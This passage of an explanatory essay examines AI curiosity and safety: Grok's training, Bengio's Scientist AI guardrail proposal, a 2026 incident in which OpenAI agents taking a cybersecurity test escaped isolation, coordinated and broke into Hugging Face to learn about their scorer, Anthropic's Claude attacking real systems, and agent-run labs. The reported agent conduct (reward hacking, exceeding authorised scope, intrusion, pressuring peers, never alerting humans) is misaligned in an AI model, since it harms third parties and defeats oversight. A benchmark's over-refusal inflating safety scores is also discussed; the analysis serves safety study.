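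By the summer of 2026 Musk sounded resigned. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that he was still worried about the risks but advised people to "look on the bright side", since AI seemed set to advance faster whatever happened. In August he told staff at Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had bought, that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, asks why it would matter who built it first if nobody could control it. It could matter if the goals chosen by the first builder lasted after control was gone, as Musk seems to believe, but the plan then depends entirely on SpaceX's ability to instil the goals it chooses.

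### Curiosity in Grok's training

SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. That June, in the prospectus summary of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX called Grok a "truth-seeking AI model" and defined truth seeking as the "relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", based on evidence and logic. The summary doesn't mention curiosity. The company describes its goal as explaining the universe as accurately as current knowledge allows, although "pursuit" could suggest an AI that looks for new knowledge.

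Musk described the training in similar terms, telling Patel that Grok should start from axioms as close to true as possible and draw conclusions that follow from them. He said developers would in future train AI by testing its designs against reality, because no one can fool physics. Patel pointed out that an AI could satisfy the laws of physics and still deceive the people checking its work. Musk proposed building "debuggers" that trace a mistake or a deception to its origin inside the model. These methods reward or check correct answers, but they don't reward the AI for choosing what to investigate or for how much it learns.

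The clearest sign of curiosity in Grok is in its system prompt, the text a model receives before a conversation. Willison, a programmer who follows changes to these prompts, reproduced one for a version called Grok 4 Heavy. It begins, "You are Grok, a curious AI". A system prompt can change how a model talks, but it is not evidence that xAI trained the model to value knowledge. There seems to be no published evidence that xAI used a curiosity reward to train Grok, but companies keep much of their training secret, so it could have used one without announcing it.

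Grok's record shows how hard it is to instil even the simpler trait. Fortune (2025) reports that in July 2025 Grok attacked Jews in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares note that xAI had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Musk complained that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Soon afterwards, Willison records, xAI found that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, sometimes searched for what Musk or the company had said and matched its answer to that. The company added an instruction that Grok's responses must come from its own independent analysis.

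This was a chatbot following its prompts badly, so it is weak evidence about how a superintelligence would behave. But xAI wanted a model that sought the truth, and for a while its model looked up Musk's opinions instead. Alexander had warned about this kind of substitution two years earlier.

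## Yoshua Bengio's proposal for an AI that explains without acting

Musk hoped that a superintelligence would spare people because it was curious about them. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and deep learning pioneer, wants an AI that understands the world but has no wishes about it, not even a wish to learn more. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this design Scientist AI. LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is trying to build it.

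### Separating understanding from acting

Today's AI agents learn by imitating human writing and by earning rewards for results. Bengio and colleagues think both methods can give a system goals that nobody chose. People have goals, so a system that imitates them may pick some up, and a system that earns rewards has a reason to keep itself running.

Bengio and his colleagues divide agency into three parts. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but have no affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. They would therefore keep the intelligence, remove the goals and limit the system's actions to reporting probabilities.

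The knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau and his co-authors is goal-directed in this sense, because it prefers futures in which it learns more. The Scientist AI's training rewards it only for explaining a fixed set of data, so it can improve its score by changing its own internal settings, but not by changing the world or collecting new observations.

### The world model and the inference machine

The first part of the system, the world model, generates causal theories that could explain the data. It gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data well. It penalizes length as AIXI does, so ten bits of hidden instructions would make a theory 1,024 times less likely.

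The second part, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and estimates the probability that the answer is true, averaged over the theories. Suppose two theories about a drug explain the existing data equally well. According to one, a high dose would harm 20% of patients, and according to the other it would harm nobody. The chance that a given patient comes to harm is then

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1

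An ordinary neural network might settle on the second theory and report no danger, since its training gives it no reason to keep both.

The world model and the inference machine are separate because a theory can be short even when its consequences are hard to work out. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. The world model can also generate practice examples for the inference machine, so the inference machine could keep improving with more computing power and no new data. As computing power grows, it should converge on the one correct probability for each question, given the data and the starting assumptions. So far, researchers have tried these methods only on small, specialised theories, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown the methods will work at the scale of today's leading models.

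Much of the training data would be human writing, which contains mistakes and lies. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), explains that the system would record who said what. For example, it would record as true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth, but would treat the claim itself, which is false, as a hypothesis to assess. If flat-Earth articles flooded the internet, the system would learn more about the people who write them and need not revise its view of the Earth's shape. Recording who said what should also help it explain the writers' goals without adopting them.

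### Three proposed uses

Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could help human researchers by proposing theories and experiments. It could also help them find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how. They would rather not ask an agent, because it might hide a flaw in the design to serve its own goals.

The third use is as a guardrail that checks each action another AI proposes. It would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that the action breaks at least one of them, and block the action if that chance is too high. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining such a guardrail with independent verification and operational controls, so that safety does not depend on one predictor.

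### How it would choose experiments

In the 2025 design, a separate neural network called the experiment generator proposes experiments, and people carry them out or simulate them. The generator is more likely to propose experiments with a larger expected information gain. To train it, the system picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory from the world model and generates a result that would follow from the theory. It then calculates how strongly that result would support the theory. After many such rounds, a second network learns to estimate the information gain of a new experiment directly.

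This is close to what a curious agent does. Take the earlier choice between a harmless test worth 0.19 bits and one that injures a patient and is worth 1 bit. If the generator proposed each in proportion to its information gain, it would propose the harmful test with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 0.19) ≈ 0.84

The pure knowledge-seeker would always choose it if it considered only the next step, so the generator is only slightly better. In Bengio and colleagues' proposal, the safety comes from using the Scientist AI as a guardrail to screen out dangerous or unethical experiments, and from leaving people to decide whether to run the rest.

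The guardrail should work well when the danger is one of the possible answers to the question being studied. Suppose a system had given even odds that H5N1 could become transmissible between ferrets. An experiment certain to settle the question would have provided one bit of information, but with a 50% chance of creating a dangerous virus. That risk would have exceeded any cautious threshold, so the guardrail would have blocked the experiment. The guardrail would work less well if none of its theories included the danger. The designers of Castle Bravo had a similar blind spot when they treated lithium-7 as inert.

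*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests giving the guardrail a range of probabilities for harm instead of a single figure. The guardrail could then use the top of the range to decide whether to allow an action, reject it or refer the decision elsewhere. This would make it more cautious about poorly understood experiments, although a range can still fail to account for a danger that nobody has thought of.

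The generator might also cheat to gain information, such as by tampering with the source of the data. The proposed remedy is to rule out such plans when defining the experiment, and to have the system reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect.

LawZero's 2026 overview describes a more passive system. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit the data equally well, the Scientist AI "rests in that ambiguity" and averages the two. It has no drive to find out which is right, and they add that users would have no way to give it one. They acknowledge the old fear about detached science, that "scientifically illuminating real-world experiments can be harmful".

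The two accounts are compatible if the predictor is the passive part and people attach the experiment generator to it. But the claim about users seems too strong. To calculate an experiment's information gain, a person needs only the probability of each theory and of each result under each theory, which the predictor is designed to estimate. A user could therefore rank experiments with a short program, even if the predictor had no goal involving the ranking.

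### Which routes to harm it would close

Of the four routes to harm, the design best addresses running dangerous experiments and harming their subjects. The predictor would have neither the motive nor the equipment to run a dangerous experiment. It would also have no reason to seek computers, money or access, which is the third route. However, the people who use its answers, or the software around it, could still cause harm by any of these three routes.

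The fourth route, a dangerous result, stays open because a system that reasons well from published data might reach a hazardous conclusion without any experiment. Bengio and colleagues list the design of biological weapons, explosives and propaganda among the possible misuses, and propose that a second copy of the system refuse to release harmful answers. Fornasiere and colleagues also want governments or developers to restrict access. They think a public version could be safe if users could ask only factual questions, not questions about how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug.

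These filters would stop many requests, but a refusal can also reveal information. If the system answered 99 questions about a subject and declined the hundredth, a careful adversary would know which one to investigate. Bostrom gave a similar warning about clumsy secrecy.

### LawZero's disinterested predictor

In July 2026 LawZero published a formal argument that training is unlikely to give the predictor hidden goals (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in what its predictions bring about. It requires "consequence-invariant" training, which never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers, though the predictor may still forecast those effects.

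In a toy example from the paper, predictions influence whether a number moves up or down. A consequence-invariant predictor has to treat mirror-image situations alike, so any push towards +5 must come with an equal push towards −5 in the mirrored position. The predictor therefore can't steer the number to +5 from both sides. It could still steer the number to zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

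The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. "Dangerous" here means that, even behind its guardrail, the predictor would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers. The limit is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are sorted into groups with similar training scores, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

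The theorem follows in a few lines once its assumptions are granted, so nearly everything depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because training contains no signal that points towards harm. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made them all would be

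0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors would probably be far from independent. A network that wrongly learned to treat one kind of remark as harmless would make the same mistake with all 100 users. In an appendix, they concede that the rarity of dangerous predictors could "collapse" if training barely penalized harmful errors. Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could test the claim by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues note that such tests could refute the claim but could not confirm it on their own.

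For hazardous research, what the safety argument excludes matters more than the size of the bound. The argument doesn't cover misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data. It defines safety by what the data support rather than by the truth, so a perfectly honest predictor could still approve a dangerous experiment. It also assumes that individually acceptable answers don't add up to serious harm, which may be false if a user splits a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions.

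The results so far are theoretical. The paper states what the step that sorts facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished method for it. LawZero's *Research* page lists an experiment in which existing language models detected disturbances to their own internal activity, but this did not test Scientist AI. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, says the organisation's case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee.

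Bengio has also said that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, according to the summary of a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to report what it believes. The 2026 paper describes this problem as only partly solved, because a network could hold beliefs that it never puts into words.

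### Whether science needs an agent

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the best science comes from actively seeking information, so a passive system will fall behind. It also argues that an AI can't learn what causes what from correlations alone, unless it acts or starts with assumptions about causes. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. Another commenter answered that this would make the system an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

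The objection about causes is weaker than it looks, because a system can learn from experiments it did not run. A predictor with the results of a randomised trial can learn what a drug does without giving it to anyone. Bengio and colleagues plan to include such data, and they allow people or separate, audited software to gather more. The objection about speed is harder to answer, because a system that needs people to approve and run each experiment will learn more slowly than an agent with its own laboratory. The delay also gives people a chance to stop an experiment.

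Audited software would reduce the delay but reintroduce some of the risk. The 2026 paper permits searches, simulations and other tools if they make the current answer more accurate, and says that any learned component that selects them should be judged by that improvement in accuracy. Such a component would have a limited objective of seeking knowledge. Its safety would depend on the guardrail and the tools it could reach, because the theorem covers only the predictor.

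### Turning the predictor into an agent

The 2025 paper explains how someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. A program would query the Scientist AI about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and repeat. The Scientist AI would need no goal of its own, because the program would supply one. The LessWrong post describes a related case in which a user asks how to cure cancer and receives a plan that includes building an agent.

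Bengio and colleagues reply that a second copy of the system could block dangerous questions and answers, but they accept that technical measures are not enough without security, laws and treaties. This seems right because, although their design makes an agent less likely to arise by accident, anyone who obtained the system without its guardrail could build one on purpose.

Competitors may also build agents regardless of what LawZero does. Bengio and colleagues agree that companies and countries are racing to build them, and they see global coordination as the only solution. They hope an agreement would be easier to reach if there were a safer way to get many of the benefits. Until then, the Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail on other developers' agents. LawZero is now also researching agents built on its own predictor.

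This objection is weakest when the system is used as a guardrail, but a guardrail is hard to build. Bengio and colleagues say that it must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the companies building the agents. LawZero also intends to train the full system from scratch, to avoid the human drives that existing language models may have absorbed. Its short-term plan is to adapt one of those models as a guardrail, which would be quicker but would leave the risk of those drives in place.

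## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

Bengio wants an AI with no reason to seek computers or access. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents had such a reason, and they broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. The most detailed account of their motives comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote as they worked, and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

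### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, uses 898 tasks to measure how well an AI system can attack software. In each one, the agent gets a program with a specified flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions warned agents that they would fail if they used any other method. But not every flaw can be exploited, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to attack as intended.

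Starting on July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some of them for days. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 joined the attack, which peaked on July 11. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours beforehand took part. The agents copied private data and source code before Hugging Face locked them out on July 13. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI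 over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected anything else that customers use.

### What the agents wanted to know

The investigators found that, within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to get the answer to any task. They held back because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read the transcript of each agent's work and fail any agent that had cheated. They then spent much of their effort looking for ways to make the scoring accept answers they had not earned. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier test runs, or even part of the scorer. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, had instead described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions.

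OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents could have passed just by submitting the answers they already had.

An instrumental agent can only use its own beliefs to judge whether more information would be useful. These agents wrongly believed that they would fail without more information, so information that was useless to them seemed extremely valuable. They also could not test this belief by submitting early and trying again, because each agent's run ended after its one submission.

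The investigators used AI systems to label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several, including these:

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
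| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was to learn about the scorer for about 60 of the agents, and to find solutions or records for about 30. The investigators warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

### Experiments for the benefit of others

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to produce information for the other agents. They ran experiments that could crash their own run or ruin the program they were supposed to attack, or they used their final submission to test the scoring. Several runs ended early as a result.

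Agents with plenty of time left recruited others that were about to run out, and sometimes pressured them. One told a reluctant volunteer that it had already spoiled its own chance of passing, but that the result could save hundreds of others. Another agent still had a very large budget but concluded "Sacrifice rational" after deciding that its own prospects were probably close to zero.

The agent that first proposed one of these experiments instead cancelled it, as an instrumental agent would. Shortly before submitting, it had estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might have more than a 20% chance of making the agent fail.

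### Knowing it was out of bounds

The agents often recognised that they were doing something OpenAI had not intended, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that decided the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it".

At least one agent declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another refused to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but otherwise continued. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the other agents first. One of them vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent obeyed. This was a crude form of prior review, but the reviewer had made the discovery that started the attack.

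In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human. Between three and six considered it but apparently gave up the idea because it was not their task or they saw no easy way to do it.

### Curiosity or a passing score

The agents' excitement suggests curiosity. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered other agents to talk to, and another announced a "MAJOR BREAKTHROUGH!" Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share. One agent gave "intellectual value" as a reason for making something it did not need, according to the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning.

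The excitement is weak evidence of curiosity, because language models learn from human writing how people react to a breakthrough, and someone who only wants to pass a test is also pleased to find help. Exploring without a clear purpose is better evidence, but an agent may do that because exploration sometimes turns up something useful. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an advanced AI would explore for this reason.

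In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives figures that favour the instrumental reading. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, yet 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from this group. Comparing the two groups task by task gives

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as one of the others. Part of the difference may come from time, since an agent that solves its task stops and has less opportunity to look around. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join in. But an agent that valued exploration for its own sake would have had a reason to put off finishing an easy task.

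The experiments that agents ran at risk to themselves also count against curiosity as the motive, because an agent that shuts down before the result arrives learns nothing from it. An agent that wanted only knowledge would have let others take the risk and then read their results. These experiments also don't fit the simplest instrumental explanation, that each agent wanted only to pass its own test. Many agents wrote about helping their "peers", and OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents. It seems most likely that the agents wanted information to help themselves or the group pass.

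Engländer's agents, by contrast, mostly ignored ready-made solutions, perhaps because they had tasks they could hope to solve. Instrumental knowledge seeking could explain both why agents ignore a shortcut when the task is manageable and why they search everywhere when it is impossible. Neither behavior suggests that the agents valued learning for its own sake.

A direct test would be to tell a new group of agents exactly how the scoring works and see whether they still try to get into Hugging Face. The investigators could not run this test on the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. The result would matter for prevention because if the agents were only trying to pass, removing the impossible tasks would remove much of their motive, but curious agents would still have a reason to explore.

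### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the company and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators spent six days at the company. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credit. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

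The transcripts often ran to many millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors and often accepted the agents' point of view. The investigators did not notice it lying but could not rule that out.

The motive labels came from this kind of analysis, and nobody checked them in detail. The finding about the scorer is probably the most reliable, because it applied to almost every agent and matches what they wrote to one another. The figure of 44 for opportunistic exploration is much less certain, because deciding whether an agent is exploring or looking for something specific takes more judgement.

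### OpenAI's account

OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more than the investigators do, but both describe the agents as trying to pass. OpenAI classifies the incident as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend.

OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour in training. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent gained unauthorised access, changed the time and received its reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The rewards were for completing tasks rather than for learning, but they taught the model that forbidden exploration could help it succeed. Such training might eventually make a model value exploration for its own sake, although the agents' behaviour in July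 shows little sign of this.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. In the company's experiments, the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during the test.

OpenAI had several warnings. In May, an agent that could not reach a protein database left a note asking other agents for it, and more agents soon began leaving notes. On June 27, staff traced a security alert to agents taking the ExploitGym test and decided not to stop the test. After the agents caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI found and fixed some of the weaknesses they had used, and restarted the tests on July 7. It linked its agents to the break-in only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI has since tightened its safeguards,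 and it accepts that it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

### California's lawsuit

In August, CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had asked OpenAI for more details and that Alabama's had issued a subpoena. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

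Xinhua reports that Bonta also alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If he is right, the July incident looks less like an outlier, even if few of the others were as serious. In a report published in May, METR counted 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions at several companies.

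*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". That seems too strong for the attack itself, which involved hundreds of agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated. But OpenAI had known since May that its agents sometimes got around restrictions, and in early July it saw ExploitGym agents do so.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to look for similar cases in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems, and the company later found a fourth. In each case, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data and was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet.

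In its fuller assessment that September, Anthropic found that the models misread evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they kept pursuing the task even when it could do harm. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each Claude worked alone. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. These cases therefore support the curiosity reading even less, although Anthropic was judging its own models. It has agreed to an investigation by METR with broader access than OpenAI gave, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

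In July, Anthropic explained the attacks by saying that Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote. The same caution applies to the motives of OpenAI's agents, which the investigators inferred largely from written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers also restarted the models partway through an incident and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, behaved much the same when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

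Several times during the incident, Mythos 5 noted that its next step would work whether the systems were real or simulated. An agent that wants only the hidden data then has no reason to find out whether its victims are real, though a curious agent might still have wanted to know. Another of Anthropic's models spent a long time on the question and wrongly concluded that it was using a complete replica of the internet. It stopped the attack when it realised its mistake, but in most of the researchers' reruns it carried on.

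## Laboratories run by AI agents

At Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents control robotic arms, pipettes and a DNA sequencer, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face could act only through computers. The university's laboratory, AutoDNA, takes a request in ordinary language, plans a molecular biology experiment and carries it out. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that *Nature* published the team's results on November 4, 2026.

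### What AutoDNA's agents decide

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describe an earlier version with six agents, each using a large language model. They work in a cycle:

1. A planner drafts possible procedures, with help from an agent that searches the scientific literature.
2. A third agent keeps track of the chemicals in stock, and the planner drops any procedure the laboratory can't supply.
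3. A fourth agent writes code that tells the instruments what to do.
4. A fifth schedules the instruments, runs the code and checks the results.
5. The planner decides whether the results are good enough. If they aren't, the sixth agent suggests what went wrong, and the cycle starts again.

The user sets the goal, and the agents decide almost everything else, including what to vary. In one demonstration, the user asked for a way to make DNA with the highest yield and then in the shortest time. Over several rounds, the agents raised the yield of each step from 93% to 98% by changing ingredients and concentrations that nobody had told them to consider. When they then tried a shorter reaction time, the yield fell slightly and the planner stopped.

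This was instrumental knowledge seeking. A curious agent would have had a reason to continue, because there was plenty left to learn about the reaction.

In the most complicated demonstration, AutoDNA stored a sentence attributed to Stephen Hawking in 78 short strands of DNA and read it back correctly. The 2025 version took almost seven days and 9,365 hardware operations, and the version in *Nature* used 11,382 operations. EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026) adds that AutoDNA identified a cancer mutation that clinical testing had also found, and that it ran several experiments at once 3.2 times as fast as before.

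### What people still do

EconoTimes reports that people only maintained the equipment and restocked supplies. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, reports that people did more, including building and configuring the laboratory, preparing the chemicals, helping after a few equipment failures and interpreting some of the results. Turner also notes that the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals, and that they don't show whether a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work.

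In *Nature*'s news coverage, which Turner quotes, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks worried that AutoDNA has too little human supervision, because once people start an experiment they no longer take part in it and can't follow what is happening. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety and security plan, with human authorisation at certain steps and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

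Someone who spent ten seconds watching each of the 11,382 operations would need almost 32 hours. It would also be mostly pointless, because many of the operations just move a tube or a little liquid from one place to another. Reading the plan would be much faster, and a dangerous choice would appear there. But the planner can rewrite the plan after every round, so someone who approved only the original request might not know what the laboratory was doing by the fifth round.

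### Running an experiment safely and choosing a safe one

Before a run, AutoDNA tests the instrument code in a simulation, which might catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument. In an early demonstration, the agent that writes the code found that it had left out a step. Without that step, the instruments would have worked on empty containers. The agent also worked out, without instructions, that the tubes had to be closed during the reaction.

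These are matters of operational safety, which concerns whether an experiment works as planned without injuring anyone. Whether anyone should do the experiment is a separate question. In a commentary for *Nature*, again quoted by Turner, James Zou wrote that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and recommended screening proposed experiments before they begin.

A simulation that checks only whether laboratory equipment will do its job can approve a dangerous experiment. It would have approved the bird flu experiments, which both laboratories conducted under rigorous safety conditions and which alarmed people because they succeeded. Better equipment would have made the dangerous result more likely. An experiment with a harmless purpose can also be dangerous if the procedure is unsafe. For example, a student who heats a flammable solvent carelessly may start a fire.

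The two judgements also require different knowledge. To run an experiment safely, an agent has to understand the instruments and chemicals. To decide whether to run it, the agent has to consider what people could do with the result, whether a safer method would answer the same question, and whether the answer is worth the risk, none of which is covered in an instrument manual.

None of the six agents in the 2025 version was assigned to make that second judgement. The planner rejected some procedures before they reached the instruments, but it did so because supplies were lacking. This limits what AutoDNA can do, but it leaves the safety decision to whoever stocks the laboratory.

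GEN, a biotechnology magazine, quotes a scientist who compares automated laboratories to self-driving cars and wants people to concentrate on "setting destinations". Setting the goal is not enough to prevent harm if the agent's choice of method can also be dangerous. For example, an agent that has to find out why a treatment fails can do so with a harmless test or with one that injures a patient.

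Zou uses the term biosecurity, which usually concerns people who want to do harm. Screening an experiment would also help when an agent's user intends no harm, because the screener looks at the experiment and doesn't have to guess anyone's motives. Screening matters more as laboratories like AutoDNA shorten the time between design and production, because the 2026 US policy generally exempts research done only on a computer.

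### Tests of whether models recognise hazards

An AI system might choose a hazardous experiment because it doesn't recognize the hazard, or it might recognize the hazard and go ahead anyway. Most of the evidence is about the first possibility.

In *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 descriptions of laboratory work. The best model, GPT-4o, got about 87% of the text-only questions right. The models did worse when they had to list the hazards in a described situation, and none scored above 70%. On average, they covered 70% of the most common hazards but only 53% of the problems that could come from misusing equipment or materials. They often concentrated on one dramatic danger and overlooked others.

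GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored highest at listing hazards, but it wrote longer lists than the other models and so had more chances to match the experts' answers. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better.

The newest of these models date from early 2025, so current models would probably score much higher. But Zhou and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not consistently better at the realistic scenarios, which makes it hard to guess how much has changed. The test also covers only operational safety, meaning that the model has to say what might go wrong in an experiment someone else has already chosen.

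*LABSHIELD* (2026) extends this kind of testing to robots, which have to reason about visible hazards while planning what to do in a laboratory.

### Tests of what research agents do

*SafeScientist*, by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), is more relevant to the choice of experiment. They built an AI scientist with several safety monitors, and a benchmark, SciSafetyBench, with 240 risky research tasks in six fields. In half of the tasks the user means harm, openly or in disguise. In the other half the user means well, but the research could have bad consequences or is dangerous to carry out.

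On 20 biology tasks, the full system scored 4.83 out of 5 for safety, against 2.45 for two earlier AI scientists. But it refused 90% of the tasks, and Zhu and colleagues gave every refusal a 5. The average for the two tasks it accepted must therefore have been

(20 × 4.83 − 18 × 5) ÷ 2 = 3.3

A version of the system that refused nothing also scored 3.3. So the filter improved the score by refusing tasks, and there is no sign that it made the remaining research safer. If the 20 tasks were typical of the benchmark, around half came from users with no bad intentions and the system must have refused most of those too, which would make a laboratory unlikely to keep the filter on.

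Zhu and colleagues also gave agents 120 tasks with simulated scientific instruments. When the user was well-meaning, only 43.3% of the agents' instructions to the instruments followed the safety rules. With a monitor, 50% did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is the most direct evidence here that a research agent will do something unsafe when nobody wants it to. However, the agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now old, and they did not choose the experiments. Their mistakes were settings that could make an instrument dangerous.

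*SciTrace* (2026) adds a check on whole sequences of tool use to find dangers that SafeScientist's monitor misses. This makes sense for research agents, since a procedure can be dangerous even if each step looks ordinary.

The best evidence on recent models comes from simulated offices. In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave four models 110 harmless requests. In one, a manager asks for a meeting about an employee who is leaving, and the agent has to avoid revealing the departure in a shared calendar. Each model tried each task five times. An attempt counted as safe if the agent finished the task without doing harm or stopped to ask the user.

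| Model | Tasks with no unsafe action in five attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.1% |

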